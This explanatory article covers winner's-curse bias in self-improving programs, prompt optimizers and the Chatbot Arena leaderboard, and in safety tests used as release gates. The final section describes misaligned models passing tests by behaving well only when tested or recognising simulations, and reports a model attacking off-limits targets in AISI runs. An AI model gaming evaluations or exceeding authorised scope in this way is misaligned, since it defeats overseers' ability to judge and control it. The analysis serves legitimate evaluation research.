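### The lucky incumbent

Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but gets 12 of the 16 selection questions right, a score of 75%. A proposal with a true accuracy of 70% would be a large improvement, but it will score 70% on average, so it will usually lose. The incumbent keeps its lucky score for as long as the program uses the same questions, and every later proposal has to beat that score.

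Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how many proposals such a program accepts when none is better or worse than the starting version. The program considers one proposal at a time and accepts it only if it has the highest score so far. If the scoring errors are independent, the first proposal has a one in two chance of being accepted, and the 99th has a one in 100 chance. On average, the program accepts 4.2 of the 99 proposals. It would accept about half of them if it used new questions for each comparison. Real proposals share some of their errors, so these numbers are a reference point rather than a forecast.

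Hu and Tang's results fit this explanation, which they call *lock-in*. With 16 questions, the incumbent's excess score, relative to the starting instruction's, averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after the tenth. Changes that replaced an already selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points, instead of the 9.7 the model predicts for new questions. One would expect this if a later proposal had to overcome the incumbent's luck as well as its true quality.

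They do not claim to have isolated the cause. The proposals are rewrites of the incumbent, so they may get lucky on the same questions. The bar would then rise by less than the full amount by which the incumbent's score overstates its performance. It is also unclear whether the bar keeps out real improvements. In the later rounds, 14% of proposals had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, and almost none of them scored high enough to replace the incumbent. But the held-out test has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so many of those proposals may not have been real improvements.

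One small experiment compared reusing the same selection questions with using a new set every round. Over three runs, the program accepted 33 changes with new questions, of which 39% were harmful, and 16 with reused questions, of which 25% were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. The current version's luckily high score on the reused questions may therefore have helped by protecting the program from mostly bad proposals. However, three runs in one setting are weak evidence, and the runs with new questions also produced fewer usable proposals per round.

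### Stricter rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang tested three stricter acceptance rules. The first used a threshold calculated from pilot runs as above, but with an allowance for shared errors. The second chose the best proposal on one half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third was a standard significance test at the 5% level. With 16 questions, a proposal can pass this test only if it gets at least five more right than the incumbent.

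On isolated decisions with new questions, the stricter rules worked as intended. With 16 questions, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average, while the pilot-based threshold raised it by 0.28. But in whole runs with a reused set, none of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance:

- The pilot-based threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, averaged over 32 pairs of runs (p = 0.06). On GSM8K it was significantly worse, perhaps because its pilot there consisted of a single run.
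- Choosing on one half and confirming on the other ended 1.6 points below, which is within the range of chance.
- The significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below on TREC for the two models, because it rejected most of the real improvements along with the harmful ones.

The incumbent's lucky score could explain why the advantage disappeared. Greedy acceptance approved a change in 44% of the isolated decisions, but in only 11% of rounds (69 of 640) in the main study's 16-question runs. If reusing the question set already makes greedy acceptance strict, a further threshold mostly removes good changes. The two percentages come from different runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

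### PACE and the value of testing each change

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, reached a more favourable conclusion about strict acceptance. PACE is a test that works like a series of bets on the questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version is right, and halves each time the incumbent is. PACE accepts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

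If the new version is no better than the current one, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds even though PACE checks the stake after every question. Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly would raise its error rate.

Shawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Both methods selected changes using 40 questions, and Shawn measured the real effects on a separate set of 120. In one experiment on GSM8K, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it was a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance approved about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42% brought no real gain. PACE accepted only the removal. Both methods reached the same final accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the largest model, PACE gained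 74 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 54, but greedy acceptance varied so much between its five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

In the other experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100% brought no real gain, while PACE accepted almost none. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy and the largest lost no accuracy, although none of the largest model's accepted changes had helped.

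Both studies found that greedy acceptance lets through many changes that don't help. In Hu and Tang's main runs with 16 questions, 19 of the 69 accepted changes lowered held-out accuracy. The studies disagree about strict testing. Shawn found that it preserves the real gains and can prevent a decline, while Hu and Tang found that the gains it misses can outweigh the losses it prevents. Hu and Tang saw an apparent decline on Banking77 in early runs, but it did not recur in the main study.

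Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the experiments were designed. Removing Shawn's harmful sentence raised accuracy by more than 50 points, a gain that almost any test would detect. When Shawn used a milder sentence that lowered accuracy by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18, which is closer to what Hu and Tang found. Their gains on TREC often came in several smaller steps, and a proposal seldom gets eight clear wins on a set of 16 questions.

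Hu and Tang tested PACE itself only on isolated decisions, so a direct comparison over whole runs is still missing. With 16 questions, PACE gained only 0.02 points per decision because it accepted almost nothing. With 128 questions, it gained 0.43, compared with 0.50 for greedy acceptance. In early whole runs on TREC, they tried a related betting test with the smaller model. It accepted nothing with 16 questions, and with 64 it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance.

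### Limits on errors over a whole run

PACE limits the risk of accepting a useless change for each proposal separately, so a program that tests 100 useless proposals could still accept about five of them. The limit also assumes that a proposal doesn't depend on the questions that test it. That assumption fails when a program reuses its selection set, because earlier results on those questions shape later proposals. Shawn acknowledges both points and relies on the experiments to show that reuse does little harm in practice.

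*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits the risk of accepting even one useless or harmful change during the whole run. One version allows the kth test an error rate of δ / (k × (k + 1)), where δ is the limit for the run. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth only 0.045%. Each test also uses questions drawn after the program has fixed its proposed change, so the earlier search can't have adapted to them.

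*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REUSE, which keeps the same questions but gives the proposing model only the decision to accept or reject each change, not the scores. The questions can then influence later proposals only through the sequence of past decisions. REUSE counts every sequence that could have occurred and divides the permitted error among them.

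This makes later improvements much harder to accept. Suppose the program considers eight proposals per round, has 2,000 test questions, and compares versions that differ on 10% of them. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a real gain has to be about 2.7 points to be accepted reliably in the first round, and about 6 points in the hundredth round, after three accepted changes. If the test had 16 questions instead of 2,000, the method would accept no changes at all.

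In their experiments, a language model repeatedly modified a program that classifies types of forest cover. REUSE reduced the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements from as much as 20.7% to zero. The final program performed within 0.04 points of the best rival methods, so avoiding false acceptances made the program's history more trustworthy without making the program better. This agrees with Hu and Tang's results, although the tasks and test sizes were very different.

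*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a system approaches the highest possible score, the remaining improvements become smaller and need more testing to confirm. This suggests a theoretical reason why strict rules run into difficulty. One of the paper's own rules can't confirm any improvement beyond a certain point, even if one exists.

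### Overstated gains in prompt optimizers

Programs that improve instructions have the same weakness. Hu and Tang examined two of them, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA asks a language model to analyse failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version that scores best on a *validation set*, which serves as the selection set. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed group of instructions, then searches among them.

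With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 45.0 points on TREC after a long run, but the real gain was 18.5, an overstatement of about 26 points. MIPROv2's largest overstatement was about 7 points, on Banking77, where its scores implied a gain of 5.0 points but the instructions it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. These overstatements are in the scores the optimizers use to choose instructions, not in GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

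A larger validation set nearly removed GEPA's overstatement on TREC but didn't increase the real gain. With the same scoring budget, GEPA could examine 91 versions using 16 questions but only nine using 256, so the wider search with the smaller set may have made up for its poorer measurements. MIPROv2 considered nearly the same instructions with either set, and the larger one nearly doubled its real gain on TREC, from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

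In other experiments, the amount of improvement lost on new questions varies. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 edited instructions gained 7.9 points on average on validation questions and 5.2 on new ones. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one optimizer run gained 15.6 points on the selection questions but lost 3.2 on new ones. A small selection set can still produce useful results. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA used only 24 validation tasks, and the chosen instructions did clearly better than the originals on 500 new tasks about other topics.

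Researchers can correct the reported gain without changing how the program selects, by scoring the first and last versions on questions the program never used. Many studies don't do this. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used for selection. That figure may be too high, because it relies partly on an AI assistant's reading of the papers, and the share was 45% in a random sample that people checked.

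Checking the reported gain on unused questions adds little scoring when the selection set is small. Hu and Tang found that, for runs with a 16-question selection set, 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and needed only a tenth as much scoring as the run itself. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average real gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so 64 questions can correct a greatly exaggerated gain without reliably showing whether a particular run made progress. Showing that reliably for gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

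## Private model variants and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

AI companies have to choose between finished versions of a model, and some have tested those versions on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard that customers and journalists use to compare companies. Researchers from several universities launched it in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

### How votes become ratings

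A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses a *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that is also common in sports rankings. Each model gets a rating, and the gap between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other:

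P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A has a rating of 1250 and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.125, the power of ten is 0.75, and A should win 1/1.75 of the time, or 57%. With a lead of 100 points, A should win 64% of the time, and with a lead of 400 points, 91%. Arena's software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate that its standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the opponents are about equally strong. After 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so two copies of the same model would be about 7 points apart on average.

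### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. It reports the ratings to the company privately and publishes ratings only for models that the public can use. A company can therefore test many variants and release the one with the highest rating.

To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,900 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's appeared shortly before it released Llama 4. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one unnamed provider tested 27 variants and then made one model public, in second place.

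The counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers could not identify 14 private models. Singh and many of the other researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. A more serious limitation is that they could not see the private ratings, so they don't know how far Meta's chosen variant was ahead of the other 26, or whether Meta chose it for its rating.

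Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies' models appeared in more battles than other models and that this gave those companies more user data to train on.

### The simulation and the live test

Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true ratings were scattered around 1200 to estimate how much a company could gain from private testing. With 20 variants, the highest measured rating was about 50 points above what the company would get without private testing. In another simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose among several variants, while the rival submitted only one.

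The researchers then tested this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

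The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable, because each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. If those are 95% margins, identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. A company could still benefit from such gaps by publishing the higher of two ratings, which would overstate its model's rating by about 6 points on average.

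The 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck, which would produce one that large only about 3% of the time. The two versions probably did differ in their appeal to voters. But Singh and colleagues describe these ratings as the extremes of what the two versions obtained, so the true gap may be smaller.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size of the effect and the claim of favouritism. LMArena simulated private testing and found that 50 tests and 3,000 votes produced a boost of about 11 points, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also notes that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

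Much of LMArena's reply concerns a claim that private testing could add over 100 points. The main text of Singh and colleagues' revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena is right that the 100-point figure has little support.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note from LMArena, makes the more important criticism. It argues that the simulation doesn't separate luck in the votes from real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a leaderboard's job.

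When the variants are identical, any lead is luck, and the two sides nearly agree on its size. Singh and colleagues calculate about 18 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. They use the approximation √(2 ln N), which Hu and Tang warned against in their study of self-improving programs. For 50 variants it gives a factor of 2.80, but the exact factor is 2.25, which lowers the result to about 14 points, compared with LMArena's 11.

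The larger figures depend on how much the variants really differ. The score model from the first section can separate the part of the winner's lead that comes from real differences from the part that comes from luck. The table shows the winner's lead in points over the average variant, assuming 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true ratings | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Luck |
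|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues call the whole lead a bias and warn that it never disappears, however many votes Arena collects. But in the bottom row, 43 of the 47 points remain because users prefer that variant, so LMArena is right that this part of the rating is accurate.

Even if the leaderboard rates two companies' models accurately, using those ratings to compare the companies may be unfair. A company that tests 27 variants can find out which one users like best, while a company that submits only one has to guess. A reader who takes the ratings as evidence of which company generally builds better models will therefore overrate the company that did more testing.

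The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about the option. LMArena answers that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI. The basic procedure was public. In March 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the leaderboard, published a policy that described anonymous tests with private results and allowed companies to withdraw a model (LMSYS, 2024). In its reply, LMArena promises that a future policy will explicitly allow several variants at once, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear.

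### What fresh votes correct

When a company uses votes to choose a variant, those votes tend to overstate how good the variant is, an instance of the winner's curse. Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias.

How quickly the rating becomes accurate depends on whether Arena keeps the early votes. If it counts all votes together, a boost of 11 points from 3,000 early votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes, and to about 1 point after another 27,000. If Arena discards the early votes, the boost disappears at once, but the rating has a wider margin of error until enough new votes arrive.

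An 11-point advantage represents a small difference in quality, since it corresponds to winning only 51.6% of battles against an otherwise equal opponent. It can still affect the ranking where models have similar scores, as with the four models ranked between identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The advantage is also largest when a model is released, when journalists and customers are most likely to look at the leaderboard.

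### What fresh votes leave in place

New votes come from the same kinds of users asking similar questions. If a variant does well because it suits those users, more votes will confirm its rating even if it is no better at anything else.

Arena's users probably differ from many companies' customers. Singh and colleagues say that developers are overrepresented among its users, and that Arena limited questions to 12,000 characters, which excludes most work with long documents. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, they found dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

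Singh and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve on Arena's questions without improving elsewhere. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. Another AI model then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena supplied 70% of the data. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge is not the same as its leaderboard. The experiment therefore can't show how much a rating based on human votes would rise, but it does make it plausible that a model could improve on Arena without improving elsewhere.

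In the bottom row of the table above, the winner has a real lead of 43 points among Arena voters. If half of the variation in the variants' true ratings came from qualities that please these voters but don't matter to a particular customer, then on average only about half of those points would reflect anything useful to that customer. Nobody knows the actual proportion, which will differ from one use to another.

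According to The Decoder, LMArena calls it "a positive thing" if private testing helps companies suit the preferences of millions of people. This view is reasonable for a general chat app, whose users may want much the same things as Arena's voters. It is less convincing for a hospital or a law firm, where a pleasant answer with an error could be worse than an awkward correct one.

### The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard

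Llama 4 raised a further problem that fresh votes can't solve, because the highly rated model was not the one Meta released for download. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described the leaderboard entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted Arena's policy as LMArena expected. It released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to examine and said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

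Even an accurate rating of the experimental version could have misled developers about the model they were downloading. More votes for that version would have made its rating more precise, but they would not have measured the released model. The remedy was to test the released version, as LMArena said it would.

Meta could have gotten a high rating by selecting the best of 27 variants, by tuning a version for human preference, or both. Singh and colleagues had no ratings for the private variants, so they couldn't measure how much each method contributed.

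### Changes to Arena's rules

In its reply, LMArena proposed marking a new model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September applies to more models but is less specific. Every model that a company tests anonymously and then releases gets a "preliminary" rating until it has "enough" fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the label appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September 2025.

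The same April 2026 policy explicitly allows companies to test several variants before release (Arena, 2026). Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a strict limit, such as three at a time, and to publish every variant's rating permanently. Arena instead limits the number of variants only by what its system can handle, and still reports their results privately. Companies can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but not one that is already public.

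Arena added a rule in this policy that addresses the problem with Llama 4. A model may appear on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its general release, but the company must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Arena can also discard early votes. In July 2026, it recalculated the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, so this may have had nothing to do with private testing. But if Arena discarded the votes a company had used to choose a variant, luck in that choice would not affect the variant's rating at all.

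Some systematic errors can be corrected without discarding votes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary conversations with a single model. It noticed that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to its formula for each bias so that neither would affect the ratings. This works because Arena knows which answer was on the left and which company made each model. It has no comparable record of whether an answer that pleased a voter was also useful.

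### Which models could really be the best

The winner's curse also affects leaderboards where every company submits only one model. When many models are closely matched, the one in first place may not be the best.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software-engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how much higher each winner scored on the sample than on the full test. After scaling this gap to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in the leading group because their likely ranks overlapped when the tasks were resampled.

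Chatbot Arena rankings can be fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change which model ranks first. They searched for the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would usually have much less effect. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons between 52 models, in 116 languages. Nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancelled out, and the top 50 models were statistically indistinguishable. Arena had collected over 3 million votes by 2025, so the full leaderboard should separate the models better than this small sample did. But more votes can't identify a single best model if users with different languages or tasks prefer different ones.

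Arena's ranking partly allows for luck by taking margins of error into account, so models whose ratings are too close to separate can share a rank. But a model's margin of error describes only the uncertainty in that model's rating. It isn't enough to tell whether the leader is better than all its rivals, which involves many comparisons at once.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studied that question using data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. When the researchers resampled the questions, the model in first place was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time. They propose publishing a set of plausible winners instead of a single leader. On the six tasks they examined, sets designed to include the true best model at least 95% of the time contained 8 to 35 models.

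They build these sets with a method called *multiple comparisons with the best*. In outline, such a method works as follows:

1. Draw a new test of the same size at random from the existing questions, allowing some questions to appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Score every model on the new test and calculate the gap between each pair of models.
3. Repeat this thousands of times to see how much the gaps vary by luck.
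4. Set a margin large enough to cover that variation for all of a model's rivals together in 95% of the repeats.
5. Remove a model only if some rival beats it by more than the margin on the original test. The models that remain are the plausible winners.

The gap between two models' scores varies more when the models differ on more individual questions. Suppose one model scores 70% on 500 questions and another scores 68%. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 1.4 points. If that happens on 40% of the questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, even though each model's score is unchanged. This is why the method needs the result for each question, not just the overall scores.

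The gap needed to remove a model also depends on the number of rivals. With a standard error of 1.4 points and one rival, a model would have to be about 2.3 points behind before the method removed it. With 20 rivals, a simple correction raises this to about 4 points, because at least one of the 20 is much more likely to lead by luck than a single rival is. The resampling method can often use a slightly smaller margin because it accounts for correlations between the models' results. In either case, the model with 68% would stay in the set.

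If the set contains 35 models, the test couldn't rule any of them out, but they may not be equally good. The test also can't correct for choices a company made before submitting a model. If a company chose one of 27 variants using the same questions, the other 26 are missing from the data, and the method treats the chosen variant's lucky score like any other. A customer could use the set as a shortlist and try the models on its own work. That would give each model a fresh test and show whether a model that Arena's voters like is also good at the customer's tasks.

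## Safety tests as a condition for release

Companies that tested private variants on Chatbot Arena were looking for the highest rating. In a safety test, the developer usually sets a minimum standard instead and holds back any model that falls short, hoping that the models it releases will be *aligned*, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. A test can only sample a model's behaviour, so some misaligned models will pass. How likely a model that passes is to be aligned depends on how often misaligned models pass and how common aligned models were before the test.

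### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and one in ten of them produces an aligned model. The safety test is right 90% of the time for aligned and misaligned models alike. If the developer trains 1,000 models with randomly chosen ideas, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass too. So a model that passes has only a 50% chance of being aligned.

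The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the test's *likelihood ratio*, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds before the test come from the *base rate*, the share of comparable candidates that succeed. Here 10% of trained models succeed, so the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 gives even odds.

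A pass means very little if the test is weaker and worse ideas leave fewer models aligned. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass moves the odds of alignment from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, or about a 2% chance. An aligned model would have to be 99 times as likely to pass for a pass to bring the odds to even. These numbers are invented because measuring a test's error rates properly would require a collection of advanced models whose alignment is known for certain, and nobody has one.

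### Discarding failures or training them away

The 50% figure assumes that the developer tests each model once, at the end of training, discards it if it fails, and starts again with another random idea. In the example, the developer needs between five and six training runs for each pass. The developer may be tempted to avoid most of these runs by using the test during training and penalising the model whenever it fails.

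A model can pass by becoming aligned, or by staying misaligned and behaving well on the test. If the second takes only a small change to the model's parameters, training will probably make that change. In the worst case, all 1,000 models then pass but only 100 are aligned, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test.

Of the 1,000 models, 810 are misaligned and would have failed the test. Training on the test does as well as discarding these models if it makes about 400 of them truly aligned, and worse if it makes fewer. In this example, penalising failures is much cheaper than discarding models, and it is the better strategy if training fixes the underlying problem at least half of the time.

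Some alignment researchers nevertheless see a fundamental difference between using a test to discard models and using it to train them. Discarding models doesn't change any of them, so the model that finally passes is a random draw from all those that would pass, and the calculation above applies exactly. Training changes the model in whatever direction raises its score. Similarly, a driving examiner learns much less from a test if the driving school has drilled its pupils on the examiner's route. A developer that detects misalignment can also abandon that model and try a different approach, though it may think its only options are to stop or to train the warning signs away.

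Real developers, though, choose their next idea by looking at why a model failed, not at random, so the test influences later models even if no training run uses its score. The self-improving programs described earlier had the same problem when they reused their selection questions. The test's influence is normally much weaker than it would be if developers trained directly on the score, but it puts ordinary practice somewhere between the two strategies.

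A stronger objection is that training signals and tests can't be cleanly separated. An ordinary training objective already rewards many things related to alignment, such as honest answers, so a developer has no untouched state to preserve. On this view, what matters is the product of the base odds and the likelihood ratio, and training on a test can raise the first while lowering the second. If it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% and cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2, a model that passes has a 57% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the developer only discards models that fail.

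Which effect is larger could depend on when in training the penalty is applied. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so a penalty then might shape what it pursues. A capable model could learn to pass the test without changing much else. Training on a badly chosen test can also make its results misleading. If developers reward a model for admitting few mistakes, a dishonest model can get a perfect score by admitting none, while an honest model with small flaws will score lower.

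The objection refutes any blanket rule against training on signs of alignment. But a developer that has trained on all its tests can't tell whether the share of aligned models rose to 40% or stayed at 10%, because its models pass either way. It can only check by keeping at least one good test out of training.

### When all the ideas fail together

So far we have treated each idea as having an independent 10% chance of working. This is unrealistic, because the ideas come from the same research community, often from the same few people, so they may share a mistaken assumption. Perhaps alignment is fairly easy and many of them work, or perhaps it is hard and none do.

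Suppose there is a 50% chance that no idea on the list works and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. The average share of ideas that work is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer keeps trying until a model passes. If 20% of the ideas work, that model has a 69% chance of being aligned. If none work, a misaligned model will eventually pass by mistake, after ten attempts on average. The developer doesn't know which situation it is in, so the chance that its released model is aligned is half of 69%, or about 35%.

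The number of failures along the way helps to tell the two situations apart:

| Failed attempts before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 3% |

The models in the top and bottom rows passed the same test, so a regulator or customer who sees only the passing result can't distinguish them. A developer should therefore report how many earlier versions failed. It could also limit its attempts in advance. With a limit of three, a released model would have a 48% chance of being aligned, but 57% of the time the developer would have nothing to release, which would make a company with competitors uncomfortable committing to the limit.

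### Adding a second test

A second test can help a great deal. In the first example, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models passed. If all 180 take another test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors, 81 of the aligned models and 9 of the misaligned ones pass again. A model that passes both tests has a 90% chance of being aligned.

If the second test makes the same errors as the first, all 180 pass again and the chance stays at 50%. Between these extremes, a test that repeats the first verdict half of the time and is otherwise independent gives a chance of 63%. Running the first test again with fresh questions removes errors due to luck but not those due to a blind spot, so it may be much less useful than a different kind of test from a different team.

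Two tests also make it safer to retry when the ideas may all fail together. A model that passes both tests after ten failed attempts has a 71% chance of being aligned, compared with 19% when there is only one test. Retrying without limit is still dangerous, because the model that eventually passes has only about a 48% chance overall of being aligned. No fallible test could raise that chance above 50%, because half of the time there is no aligned model to find.

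Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gave very different results. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and reported that the model got about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it attacked targets after being explicitly told they were off limits.

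Both results may be accurate. Everyday coding and simulated hacking are different situations, AISI ran its test without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But someone who had seen only the first result would have concluded that the new model was better behaved. OpenAI released it anyway, so "passing" here means that the company judged the results, together with its safeguards, to be good enough, even though not every test had a clean result.

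### Many generations of selection

Developers also build new models from older ones, reusing their data, designs and sometimes their parameters, so a safety test can influence which traits later models inherit. Eicher (2026) studies this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using a simulation borrowed from evolutionary biology.

Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. One is its true value, for good or ill, and the other is its alignment signal, or how good it looks on the test. A model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the questions happen to bring out, and models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative, though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone. If signal and value follow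 normal curves centred on zero and have a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, 17% at a correlation of 0.5 and 10% at 0.8.

In the simplest version, when the correlation was zero, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% to about 35%, because the test favours beliefs with a positive signal and half of those were harmful. With a perfect correlation, deceptive beliefs disappeared. Final test scores were nearly the same in both cases, between 0.39 and 0.43, so one could not tell from the scores alone whether selection had worked. Stricter selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed its final makeup.

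Another version drew beliefs from three clusters: useful ones that look good, fairly neutral ones, and harmful ones that look good. Even when only 10% of beliefs came from the harmful cluster, 32% ended up deceptive. Selection may not explain all of that difference, because each cluster is defined by its averages, so the neutral one can also contain deceptive beliefs.

Eicher then let random changes enter each generation. Under the strictest selection, these changes raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value stayed slightly below zero and fell a little as selection became stricter. The self-improving programs similarly kept finding changes that raised their scores without any real gain.

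Eicher concludes that no single remedy is enough. On its own, replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Making the signal track true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies with random changes reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant change in test scores. However, the study didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it can't show that all three are necessary.

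The simulation uses no data from real AI systems, and its beliefs have fixed values that are simply added together. It also leaves out models that recognise a test and adapt to it, which Eicher suggests adding next. Its results are best read as showing that a mediocre test, applied over many generations, can produce excellent scores without producing good models.

### Testing the training process

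Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the procedure that produces a model instead of the finished model. In his talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, he describes running the same training code in many simulated worlds, each with its own artificial training data and simulated people. A short program in each world defines failure, from unfair treatment to an AI taking control. Developers could then let disasters play out, which they can't do in reality.

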